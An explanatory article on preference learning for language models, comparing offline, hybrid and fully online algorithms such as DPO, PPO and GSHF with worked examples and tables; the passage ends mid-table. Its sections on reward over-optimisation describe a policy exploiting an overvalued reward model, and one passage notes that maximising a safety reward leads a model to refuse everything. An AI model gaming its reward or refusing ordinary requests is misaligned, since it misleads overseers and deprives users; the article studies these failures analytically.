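# Hybrid and fully online preference learning: starting from collected data or from scratch

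## How does a model learn from comparisons?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. It is usually a late step in building a chatbot. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use comparisons to push it towards the answers people prefer. Comparisons are useful because picking the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011 as a way to teach a learning agent which behaviour people want. Preference learning algorithms share most of their methods but differ in when they collect the judgements. Some collect them all before training, some collect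 part before and the rest during training, and others collect them all during training.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

In *Lecture 2* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert uses the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". Response A explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A reader compares them and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the verdict make up a preference pair. The source of the verdict is called the oracle, and it can be a paid labeller, another language model acting as judge, or, in simulations, a strong scoring model whose scores the experimenters treat as the truth.

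Oracles are noisy. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened and trained its labellers, and they still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). So the usual mathematical treatment makes the verdict a matter of probability. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of A winning depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's:

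P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the result is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. (The match between the 73% for a gap of 1 and the agreement rate at OpenAI is a coincidence. Two labellers who each pick A 73% of the time, independently, agree on only about 61% of occasions.)

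The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the sky prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can show whether one answer is better than another but not whether either is good in absolute terms. The scale of the rewards does matter, because the size of the difference determines how often the better response wins. Theoretical work, such as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), often assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference is then 1, and even at that difference the worse response wins 27% of comparisons.

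The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences fit a single ranking, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. People's preferences do not always follow this pattern. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also note that statisticians built the model for players who meet repeatedly in games, whereas a typical response appears in very few comparisons, so it is not obvious why the method should carry over. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right, though most of the theory of preference learning assumes it.

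### The objective and its solution

The model in training is a policy, written π: for each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The policy before preference learning is the base model, π₀. One might expect training simply to look for the policy with the highest average reward. That policy would give the single top-scoring response every time, and Xiong and colleagues point out what this does when the reward measures safety: the winning strategy is to decline to answer anything. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the base model:

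J(π) = average reward of π's responses − η × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number η sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, and many papers call it β.

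The objective has an exact solution. Write the reward as η log e^(r/η) and merge it with the penalty. The objective for one prompt becomes −η times the average of log[π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/η))]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), repairs that, and J turns into a constant minus η times the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution. Since a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, the best policy is the repaired distribution itself:

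π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / η) / Z(x).

In words, the optimal policy takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(reward/η), and rescales. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that the base model has only two answers to the sky prompt, the good one (A) with probability 25% and the vague one (B) with 75%, and that A's reward is higher by 1. The outcome depends heavily on η:

| η | Factor by which A gains on B, e^(1/η) | Probability of A under the optimal policy |
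|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

When η is large, the policy stays close to the base model regardless of the labels, but when η is small, a response with a modest advantage in reward can get nearly all the probability. The algorithm has only an estimate of the reward, and the exponential amplifies errors in that estimate as much as real differences in quality. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

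This solution cannot be computed directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, and nobody observes the true reward. Training algorithms use one of two methods to learn a policy from the labels.

### Fitting a reward model, then optimising against it

One route estimates the reward explicitly. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training shows it preference pairs and minimises

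−log σ(r̂(x, preferred) − r̂(x, rejected)),

where r̂ is the model's score. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. For a single pair it keeps shrinking as the gap widens, without end, because one verdict for A is equally consistent with A winning 73% of the time and A winning always. Developers typically pass over the data only once to limit this kind of overfitting.

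The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers that of the rest. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classic choice, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO repeatedly samples a batch from the current policy and makes several rounds of updates on it. It tracks the ratio between each response's new probability and its probability when sampled, though implementations for text often do this token by token. Raising the ratio past an upper limit, such as 1.2, for a better-than-expected response brings no further gain in the objective, nor does lowering it past a lower limit, such as 0.8, for a worse one.

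The band is there because each batch is sampled from the policy as it was before the updates, and after a few updates the policy has changed. Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without the band on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a band of 0.8 to 1.2. Without the band it was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

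PPO's band limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still take it far from the base model. The KL penalty, which implementations subtract from the reward model's score, limits that distance over the whole run.

A separate reward model has a considerable practical advantage because it can score responses that nobody has labelled. OpenAI's labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model, and the PPO stage then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. An algorithm can therefore keep sampling new responses from its latest policy without requesting more labels from the oracle.

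### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = η log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + η log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a verdict that contains nothing but the policy and the base model. Training adjusts the policy to make the observed verdicts as likely as possible, which means minimising

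−log σ( η log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − η log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) ),

averaged over all pairs, with A the preferred response and B the rejected one. The ratio π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) measures how much more likely A has become since training began. Its logarithm times η acts as A's reward, and the same expression for B acts as B's. The difference between them is the margin; σ turns the margin into the probability that A wins, and −log turns that probability into a loss. The KL penalty has not gone away. It enters through π₀ in the denominators, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

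In the sky example, the policy starts as a copy of the base model, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If updates bring the probability of both answers to 50%, A's ratio becomes 2 and B's becomes 2/3. With η = 1, the margin is then log 3, about 1.1, the predicted probability rises to 75% and the loss drops to 0.29. With η = 0.1, the same change in the policy gives a margin of only 0.11 and a prediction of 53%. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a prediction of 73%, and to reach it with η = 0.1, the policy would have to shift the odds between A and B by a factor of 22,026, as in the bottom row of the table.

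Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response, A, and lowers that of the rejected response, B. The update is weighted by the probability the policy currently assigns to B being better, so pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between A and B, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided B's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, the loss falls if A drops to half its old probability and B to a tenth. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the same course, illustrates this with a training run on a small model. The lost probability shifts to responses that appear in no pair, for which the data contain no judgments.

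### On-policy and off-policy responses

A response is on-policy if the current policy produced it, and off-policy if it came from an earlier version, another model or a person. Training in batches makes this distinction slightly less exact, because a batch is out of date after the first update. On-policy then means sampled from the latest version when the batch was generated. The distinction is even less exact in large systems. The Manning edition of Lambert's book explains that they often generate text on one set of machines and update weights on another, so the two copies of the model can differ and the algorithm has to correct for the mismatch.

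PPO is designed to train on on-policy responses. The original form of DPO uses pairs collected before training, ideally from the base model, and keeps them fixed while the policy changes. When the pairs come from another model, they are off-policy from the start, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses to narrow the gap. The DPO loss does not require pairs collected in advance and works equally well on pairs the policy has just generated. The choice between PPO and DPO is therefore largely separate from the choice of where the pairs come from and when the oracle labels them.

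A fixed set of pairs can become a problem because training is meant to change which responses the policy gives. Suppose that a very good explanation of the blue sky turns up once in 20,000 samples from the base model, and that its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. With η = 0.1, the optimal policy gives it about half the time, but a dataset with two base-model responses to that prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. The same arithmetic applies if the reward model overestimates the reward of a rare piece of nonsense by 1, in which case the policy learns to produce nonsense. According to Xiong and colleagues, a reward model fitted to the base model's responses typically tracks the true reward early in training, while the policy still writes similar text, and later diverges from it.

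A reward model generalises to some extent, so missing responses are not always a serious problem, and a large η keeps the policy near its data, though the policy then learns less from that data. Still, Lambert thinks DPO on fixed data can produce a solid model but not the best one, because the dataset has limited coverage, meaning how well it represents the responses a good policy would give. The obvious remedy is to collect new pairs from the improved policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes such a loop, in which new comparisons are collected on the current best policy and used to train a new reward model and then a new policy, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through PPO.

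### Starting without labels is not starting from nothing

In classical reinforcement learning, "from scratch" means starting with random weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heating on and off regardless of the temperature, then finds a sensible rule by trial and error. Learning this way would be far harder for a language model with random weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens. Practically all of them are gibberish, and an oracle's comparison of two strings of gibberish provides no useful information.

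Preference learning from scratch starts from a pretrained model, usually one that has also been trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned theirs on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations before training its reward model on any comparisons. If asked twice why the sky is blue, such a model will probably produce two readable sentences, one a bit better than the other, which is enough for an oracle to compare them. The algorithm does not yet have any estimate of the reward. If every reward is equal, the formula for the optimal policy returns the base model unchanged, so it is sensible to use the base model as the initial policy and to generate the first responses for labeling from it.

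## What separates offline, hybrid and online algorithms?

Xiong and colleagues define offline, hybrid and online algorithms by how they get judgments from the oracle about which responses are better. An offline algorithm learns from its starting dataset and never queries the oracle again. An online algorithm can query the oracle throughout training, and a hybrid algorithm does the same but begins with a starting dataset. The definitions don't depend on how many new responses the policy generates during training, which takes only computing time and no oracle queries.

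### The batch protocol

Hybrid and fully online learning follow the same procedure, which runs for T rounds and collects m new preference pairs in each. Let D be the collection of all pairs so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Train two policies, π¹ and π², on the pairs in D.
2. Draw m prompts at random and, for each prompt, sample one response from π¹ and one from π².
3. Ask the oracle which response in each pair is better.
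4. Add the m labelled pairs to D.

Hybrid and fully online runs follow the same protocol, except that before round one, D contains the starting dataset in a hybrid run and is empty in a fully online run.

The first policy, π¹, is the best one the algorithm can produce from the data so far. The algorithm chooses the second to make the comparison informative. It can be the base model, π¹ itself, or a variant of π¹ that gives less familiar responses. A fully online run has nothing to train on in round one, so both responses come from the base model or close variants of it. By round two it has m labelled pairs, so it is in much the same position as a hybrid run whose starting dataset has m pairs from the base model. A starting dataset matters more when its responses come from people or other models, or when somebody else has already paid for the labels.

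Developers have used both hybrid and fully online learning. In a blog post on alignment methods, Guo and Xiong describe Anthropic's early work on Claude as starting from scratch. Crowdworkers compared responses from the latest models, typically on a weekly cycle. Anthropic then trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to train a new policy, going back to the base model each time. Meta's Llama 2 project was hybrid. According to Xiong and colleagues, it began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, added about 1.4 million new ones, and kept the open-source ones in the mixture throughout.

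The protocol also allows a fair comparison of algorithms. In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave the offline algorithms 77,000 labelled pairs. The hybrid algorithm got 25,000 of those pairs and a budget of 52,000 new labels, with a large reward model serving as the oracle. Every algorithm therefore had the same number of labels, but only the hybrid one could choose which responses to compare for most of its labels.

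### Sorting the algorithms

We can classify most algorithms by whether they start with a dataset, whether the oracle gives new labels, and whether the responses come from the current policy. DPO and PPO are familiar by now, but the other entries in the table below need a short introduction.

Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) fits a reward model to the starting dataset and samples many responses from the base model. It keeps each response with probability exp(−(R − r)/η), where r is the response's reward and R is the highest reward any response to the prompt can get. This filter multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/η), up to a constant, so the accepted responses follow the optimal policy for that reward model. The reward model then labels pairs of accepted responses, and DPO trains on these pairs.

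*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes HyPO, which runs DPO on a starting dataset and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to control the KL penalty. GSHF (Gibbs sampling from human feedback) is Xiong and colleagues' algorithm for the batch protocol, with one version for a good starting dataset and another for a poor or empty one. XPO (exploratory preference optimization) starts without labels and adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages more varied responses. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces HPO, which extends this idea to runs that have a starting dataset.

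In DPO with online AI feedback, the current model produces two responses at each training iteration and a second language model picks the better one, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

| Algorithm | Starting dataset? | New labels from the oracle? | Responses from the current policy? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | No | Offline |
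| RSO | Yes | No | No, filtered samples from the base model | Offline |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Yes, to fit the reward model | No | Yes | Offline |
| HyPO | Yes | No | Yes, but only for the KL penalty | Offline |
| GSHF with a good starting dataset | Yes | Yes | One in each pair | Hybrid |
| HPO | Yes | Yes | One in each pair | Hybrid |
| GSHF from scratch | No | Yes | One in each pair | Fully online |
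| XPO | No | Yes | One in each pair | Fully online |
| DPO with online AI feedback | No | Yes, from an AI judge | Both | Fully online |

An algorithm's class doesn't depend on where its responses come from or whether it trains in rounds. For example, RSO can be run in several steps and still be offline. If a typical response falls short of the best one by a reward of 1, and η is 0.1, only about one response in 22,000 passes RSO's filter. To fix this, Xiong and colleagues propose lowering η in stages, with each stage sampling from the previous stage's policy. With 11 stages, about 40% of responses would pass each filter. This multi-step RSO is offline because all of its labels come from a reward model fitted to the starting dataset, even though it repeatedly samples from an improved policy, labels the samples and trains again, as an online algorithm does.

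### Why PPO can be offline

Guo and Xiong classify PPO with a frozen reward model as "on-policy but offline", even though it generates fresh responses at every step and gets a score for each. Much of the literature calls it online instead. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) refers to "online RLHF (i.e., PPO)", where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) calls the standard method "canonical online RLHF". Song and colleagues also count PPO among online methods, but they state that its reward model learns from a fixed dataset.

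The disagreement comes from classical reinforcement learning, where "online" means that the learner keeps interacting with its environment. When a robot tries a new movement, it immediately gets feedback on whether it fell over. A language model, however, can generate new responses without anyone reading them. PPO is online if the reward model counts as the environment, because the reward model scores new responses throughout training. It is not online if the environment is the person whose preferences the model should learn, since that person gives no feedback after the labelling stops.

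The second view accounts better for where information comes from. A frozen reward model depends on the starting dataset and its pretrained weights, so its score for any future response is fixed before PPO starts. Suppose the dataset contains no explanation of the blue sky in verse. The reward model will still score such a poem, but the score is a guess. A single judgment from the oracle would improve that guess, while sampling more poems would not.

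This does not make PPO equivalent to DPO on the same data, since training on pseudo-labelled new responses can get more out of a starting dataset than training on its pairs directly. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this is because a reward model has a simpler task than a policy and so generalises better from a given number of labels. They use "offline" to describe where the labels come from, not to judge the result.

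The choice of definition affects how to read a claim that online learning beats offline learning. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs better data coverage than PPO does, and present this as a separation between offline and online methods. But both methods in their comparison learn from the same fixed labels. The result is therefore about sampling from the policy and fitting a separate reward model, and it provides no direct evidence that new labels help.

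PPO can be part of a hybrid or fully online algorithm if developers retrain the reward model on new labels as the policy improves, as in the Llama 2 and Claude projects. InstructGPT's labellers compared only some PPO responses, so it is close to the border between offline and hybrid.

### How often an online algorithm asks

Researchers who agree that "online" means access to the oracle still differ over how often the algorithm should use it. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes a sequential setting, which updates the policy after each pair, from a batch setting, which collects many pairs first. It adopts the batch setting because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. Theoretical papers often use the sequential setting. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) define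 online alignment as T rounds with one pair each. In each round, the current policy generates one response, another sampling policy generates the other, and a person labels the pair. This is the batch protocol with m = 1 and an empty D.

At the opposite extreme, a run with T = 1 collects all its labels on responses from the base model and then trains once, which is hard to distinguish from offline learning on base-model pairs. So for a fixed number of labels, the number of rounds determines how close an algorithm is to offline or sequential learning, and calling it online is not very informative unless the number of rounds is also given.

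Guo and Xiong suggest that the setting affects how strong the KL penalty needs to be. InstructGPT used a penalty coefficient of about 0.02. Anthropic used 0.001 and seems to have collected labels much more often. Frequent labels can correct a policy that has drifted toward responses the reward model scores wrongly, while a policy that goes a long time without correction needs a stronger penalty. This reasoning is plausible, but two projects with different models and data are weak evidence for it.

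Guo and Xiong call an algorithm "fully online" if it queries the oracle on every training batch. This is separate from whether the algorithm starts without labels. A hybrid algorithm can query on every batch, and an algorithm that starts from scratch can query once a month.

Recent publications do not use "online" consistently. Weng and colleagues' definition agrees with Xiong and colleagues'. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, instead describes online RLHF as continuously generating training data from the evolving policy, without specifying who labels the data. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses "online" both for learning from an AI judge's fresh labels and for training against a pretrained reward model.

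In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead sort the field by who produced the text the model learns from. Their on-policy category covers any feedback on the model's own responses, including rewards, preference judgements and automatic tests. They warn that this is not the same as the distinction between offline and online. Their scheme groups PPO with a frozen reward model together with DPO with online AI feedback, which is sensible for studying the text a model trains on but not for counting labels.

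### Rival meanings of "hybrid"

"Hybrid" is also used inconsistently. For Xiong and colleagues and for Bose and colleagues, a hybrid algorithm combines old preference labels with new ones. Song and colleagues' HyPO combines old labels with new, unlabelled responses. HyPO and HPO both stand for "hybrid preference optimization", as Bose and colleagues point out. They call HyPO "essentially an offline DPO" with extra regularisation. This is accurate under their definition, but the unlabelled responses let HyPO measure how far its policy has moved from the base model on the responses it actually gives, which plain DPO never does. Song and colleagues themselves use "hybrid" for mixtures of old and new labels when they discuss other people's algorithms.

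Another combination pairs old comparisons with new numerical scores. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) studies warmPref-PS, an algorithm "warm-started" with preference data. Each new query then returns a score for one response, equal to its true reward plus random noise. Unlike comparisons, scores show how good a single response is, but people find it harder to score responses consistently than to compare them.

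Whether warmPref-PS is hybrid in Xiong and colleagues' sense depends on who gives the scores. Agnihotri and colleagues describe one application in which a model trained on the general public's preferences adapts to one user. If that user scores the responses, the algorithm gets new information about what it should learn, so it is hybrid except in the form of its feedback. Agnihotri and colleagues also note that reward models usually replace human raters in the online phase, because live ratings cost too much, and that these models typically learn from the offline preference data. The scores are then pseudo-scores, and the same algorithm is offline.

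Zhao and colleagues use "hybrid" even more loosely, for training that combines several methods in sequence, such as imitation of good answers followed by reinforcement learning. Nearly every large chatbot is trained this way.

### Does an AI judge count as an oracle?

The taxonomy depends on distinguishing an oracle from a reward model, but a formal definition does little to separate them. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) defines the oracle as a function that gives the probability that one response beats another, and any reward model also gives this probability under the Bradley-Terry model.

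Guo and Xiong count an algorithm as online if it can query the oracle or an approximation of it during training. This definition includes DPO with an AI judge. Taken literally, it would also include PPO with a frozen reward model, because the reward model approximates the oracle and PPO queries it on every batch. However, they classify this form of PPO as offline.

A better test is whether the judge can supply information about the target preferences that the algorithm does not already have. A reward model fitted to the starting dataset cannot, for the reason given above, so its verdicts are pseudo-labels. A language model trained by someone else can, and so can a reward model fitted to other people's comparisons, provided that their preferences are relevant. In a simulation, the experimenters stipulate which model supplies the target preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated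 RLHF* (2025) uses a large reward model as the oracle and trains the policy with smaller ones fitted to the oracle's verdicts, although all of them are neural networks that score text.

Self-rewarding training, which Xiong and colleagues mention as a related approach, is harder to classify. The policy judges pairs that it has produced. The labels are new, but no outside source contributes to them, so by this test they are also pseudo-labels. They could still be useful for training, because a model may be able to recognise quality that it does not reliably produce, but the same is true of labels from any reward model that generalises better than its policy.

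The term "from scratch" fits poorly when the model that judges responses was trained on preferences. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels, so they trained preference and reward models with 8 billion parameters on a broad mixture of open-source comparisons, then used such a model to label new pairs from the policy in each round. They call the procedure online. That is right for the policy, because the judge's labels give it information that was not in any labelled pair it had already seen. The term is questionable for the project as a whole, because every human preference it used had been collected before the policy's training began, as is also the case for PPO with a frozen reward model.

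Whether to count the judge's training data depends on how the judge is used. If it stands in for people in a simulation, its training data should be left out, just as a human labeller's education would be. If it permanently replaces people, its training data is in effect a starting dataset that reaches the policy through the judge. A comparison that counts only new labels would then understate how much data the fully online run used.

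The distinction is harder to draw in a larger experiment by Xiong and colleagues. They ran their online algorithm for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared the result with a model trained on UltraFeedback by offline DPO. The judge in the online run was UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and other preference datasets. Both policies therefore drew on UltraFeedback's labels, the offline one directly and the online one through the reward model.

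## Why do hybrid and online algorithms both need new labels and on-policy responses?

An algorithm that learns from comparisons estimates the reward, and its estimate will be wrong for most of the responses a language model could give. Most of these errors are harmless because neither the best policy nor the trained one ever gives those responses. Xiong and colleagues prove an identity that shows which errors matter.

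### Where the reward estimate has to be right

Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the estimate, π⋆ for the best policy, and π̂ for the policy that comes from putting r̂ into the formula for the optimal policy. J is the training objective, average true reward minus the KL penalty. The trained policy then falls short of the best one by

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = (average of r − r̂ over π⋆'s responses) + (average of r̂ − r over π̂'s responses) − η × KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂).

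So the estimate does damage if it is too low for responses the best policy would produce or too high for responses the trained policy produces. A constant error cancels out because it lowers one average by as much as it raises the other.

Suppose the base model has three kinds of answer to a prompt: A with probability 90%, B with 9% and C with 1%. A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores both correctly. C is so rare in the data that its score is a guess. With η = 0.28, an extra 0.5 in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 6, and an extra 1 multiplies them by about 36. The guess can be wrong in either direction:

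| Error | Trained policy (A, B, C) | Undervaluation, over π⋆'s responses | Overvaluation, over π̂'s responses | η × KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C deserves 1 but scores 0 | 62%, 37%, 1% | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| C deserves 0 but scores 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The reward model is wrong by the same amount in both rows, but overvaluing C does more than twice as much harm and leaves the trained policy with a lower value of J than the base model. This happens because training moves probability towards whatever the reward model overvalues, so an error that affected 1% of the base model's answers now affects 20% of the trained policy's. Xiong and colleagues point out that this also makes overvaluation hard to bound mathematically, because the same dataset determines both the error and the responses that enter the average.

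An offline algorithm can partly protect itself through pessimism. The offline version of GSHF subtracts from each score an uncertainty allowance large enough that the result is very probably below the true reward. This largely removes overvaluation, and the remaining shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses. In the example, a pessimistic algorithm would give C a low score, which risks a loss of 0.05 and avoids a loss of 0.14, but it would never learn whether C is any good.

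### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

Overvaluation gets worse as training puts more weight on the estimated reward. Take the case where C is worthless but scores 1, and lower η:

| Policy | A, B, C | KL from the base model | Estimated average reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| η = 0.28 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| η = 0.2 | 26%, 31%, 43% | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
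| η = 0.1 | 0.4%, 6%, 94% | 4.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The true reward rises at first, because B is better than A and the policy gives B more often. By η = 0.1, the policy gives C almost every time. The estimated reward is then close to its maximum, but the true reward is lower than before training.

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its verdicts, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, then levelled off and fell. With d = √KL, the curve for reinforcement learning follows

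R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL, the whole gain is gone.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula describes DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem.

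Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K). This agrees with the earlier square-root rise and adds a ceiling that depends on the data. The ceiling arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the algorithm has no information about the rest. If rewards behave like independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 2M draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. That number grows very slowly with M. For example, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 22%.

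Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for logarithmic growth. They selected or reweighted responses sampled from one model instead of training a policy, and no humans took part.

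Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. That is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but not for an algorithm that picks new pairs based on earlier labels, a case they leave to future work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also noted in 2025 that the literature lacked a systematic study of over-optimisation when developers keep retraining the reward model.

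### Comparing answers from the improved policy

Now let C be the best answer, with a reward of 1, and suppose the budget covers 1,000 labels. The probability that a pair of base-model answers includes exactly one C is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 2%. If all 1,000 pairs come from the base model, about 20 compare C with another kind of answer. About 820 contain two answers of the same kind, so they give no information about which kind is better.

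The alternative is to label 500 base-model pairs, update the policy, and spend the other 500 labels on pairs from the updated policy. The first batch has about 10 comparisons between C and another answer. If these lead to a correct estimate, the update raises the odds of B against A 6-fold and those of C against A 36-fold, so the probabilities of A, B and C go from 90%, 9% and 1% to 50%, 30% and 20%. The probability that a pair compares C with another answer is now 2 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 32%. The second batch adds about 160 such comparisons, for a total of about 170.

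With 20 comparisons, the standard error of C's estimated reward is about 0.5. At η = 0.28, an error of that size changes C's odds by a factor of 6. With 170 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.17 and the factor is 1.8.

The improvement requires both new labels and on-policy responses. The total would be 20 if the second 500 labels went to base-model pairs, and it would stay at 10 if the updated policy generated a million responses that nobody labelled.

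It also requires the first batch of labels to be roughly right. Even if C wins 73% of its comparisons on average, it will lose most of a set of 10 about 3% of the time. If the reward model then gives C a score of 0, the updated policy produces C only 0.7% of the time, and the next 500 pairs contain about 7 comparisons with it, fewer than the base model would have supplied. If C is instead worthless and the reward model overvalues it, the policy produces C 20% of the time, and about 160 of the next 500 labels can be used to correct the mistake. On-policy labels therefore correct overvaluation quickly and undervaluation slowly, which is why some algorithms add exploration.

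### How many labels can on-policy sampling save?

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this reasoning into bounds on the number of labels. They study a simplified policy that describes each response by a list of numerical features φ and gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y)).

Training adjusts only the vector θ. The base model has θ = 0, the best policy lies within distance R of the base model, and the aim is to get within distance ε of the best policy.

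Coverage can be measured by a number, Cov, which compares how much the features vary across the best policy's responses with how much they vary across the responses of the policy that supplies the pairs. If Cov is 1, the best policy's features vary no more than the sampled ones in any direction. If it is 10,000, there may be some direction in which the best policy's features have 10,000 times the variance of the sampled ones, so the pairs contain very little information about that direction. Kim and colleagues take the largest Cov over all sampling policies within a given distance of the best one. When that distance is the full R, the largest Cov can be as high as about e^R.

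Their lower bound concerns algorithms that use only pairs from the base model. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs on the order of

Cov / ε²

labels. For on-policy DPO, which samples each batch from the latest policy, they prove that a number of labels on the order of

Cov × ln(R/ε) or (R²/ε²) × ln(R/ε), whichever is larger,

is enough. If Cov = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the base-model route needs on the order of 1,000,000 labels. The on-policy route needs about 46,000, because Cov and R²/ε² are both 10,000 and ln(100) is about 4.6.

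The saving comes from a feedback loop between accuracy and coverage. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, if the policy is now at distance r from the best one and the next batch has n labels, the next distance is about

R × √(Cov(r) / n).

A more accurate policy has better coverage, so the same number of labels brings a larger improvement in the next round. To see how fast this works, suppose that Cov(r) = e^r and R = 10, and label 90,000 pairs per round:

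| Round | Labels so far | Distance from the best policy | Cov at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 4.9 | 141 |
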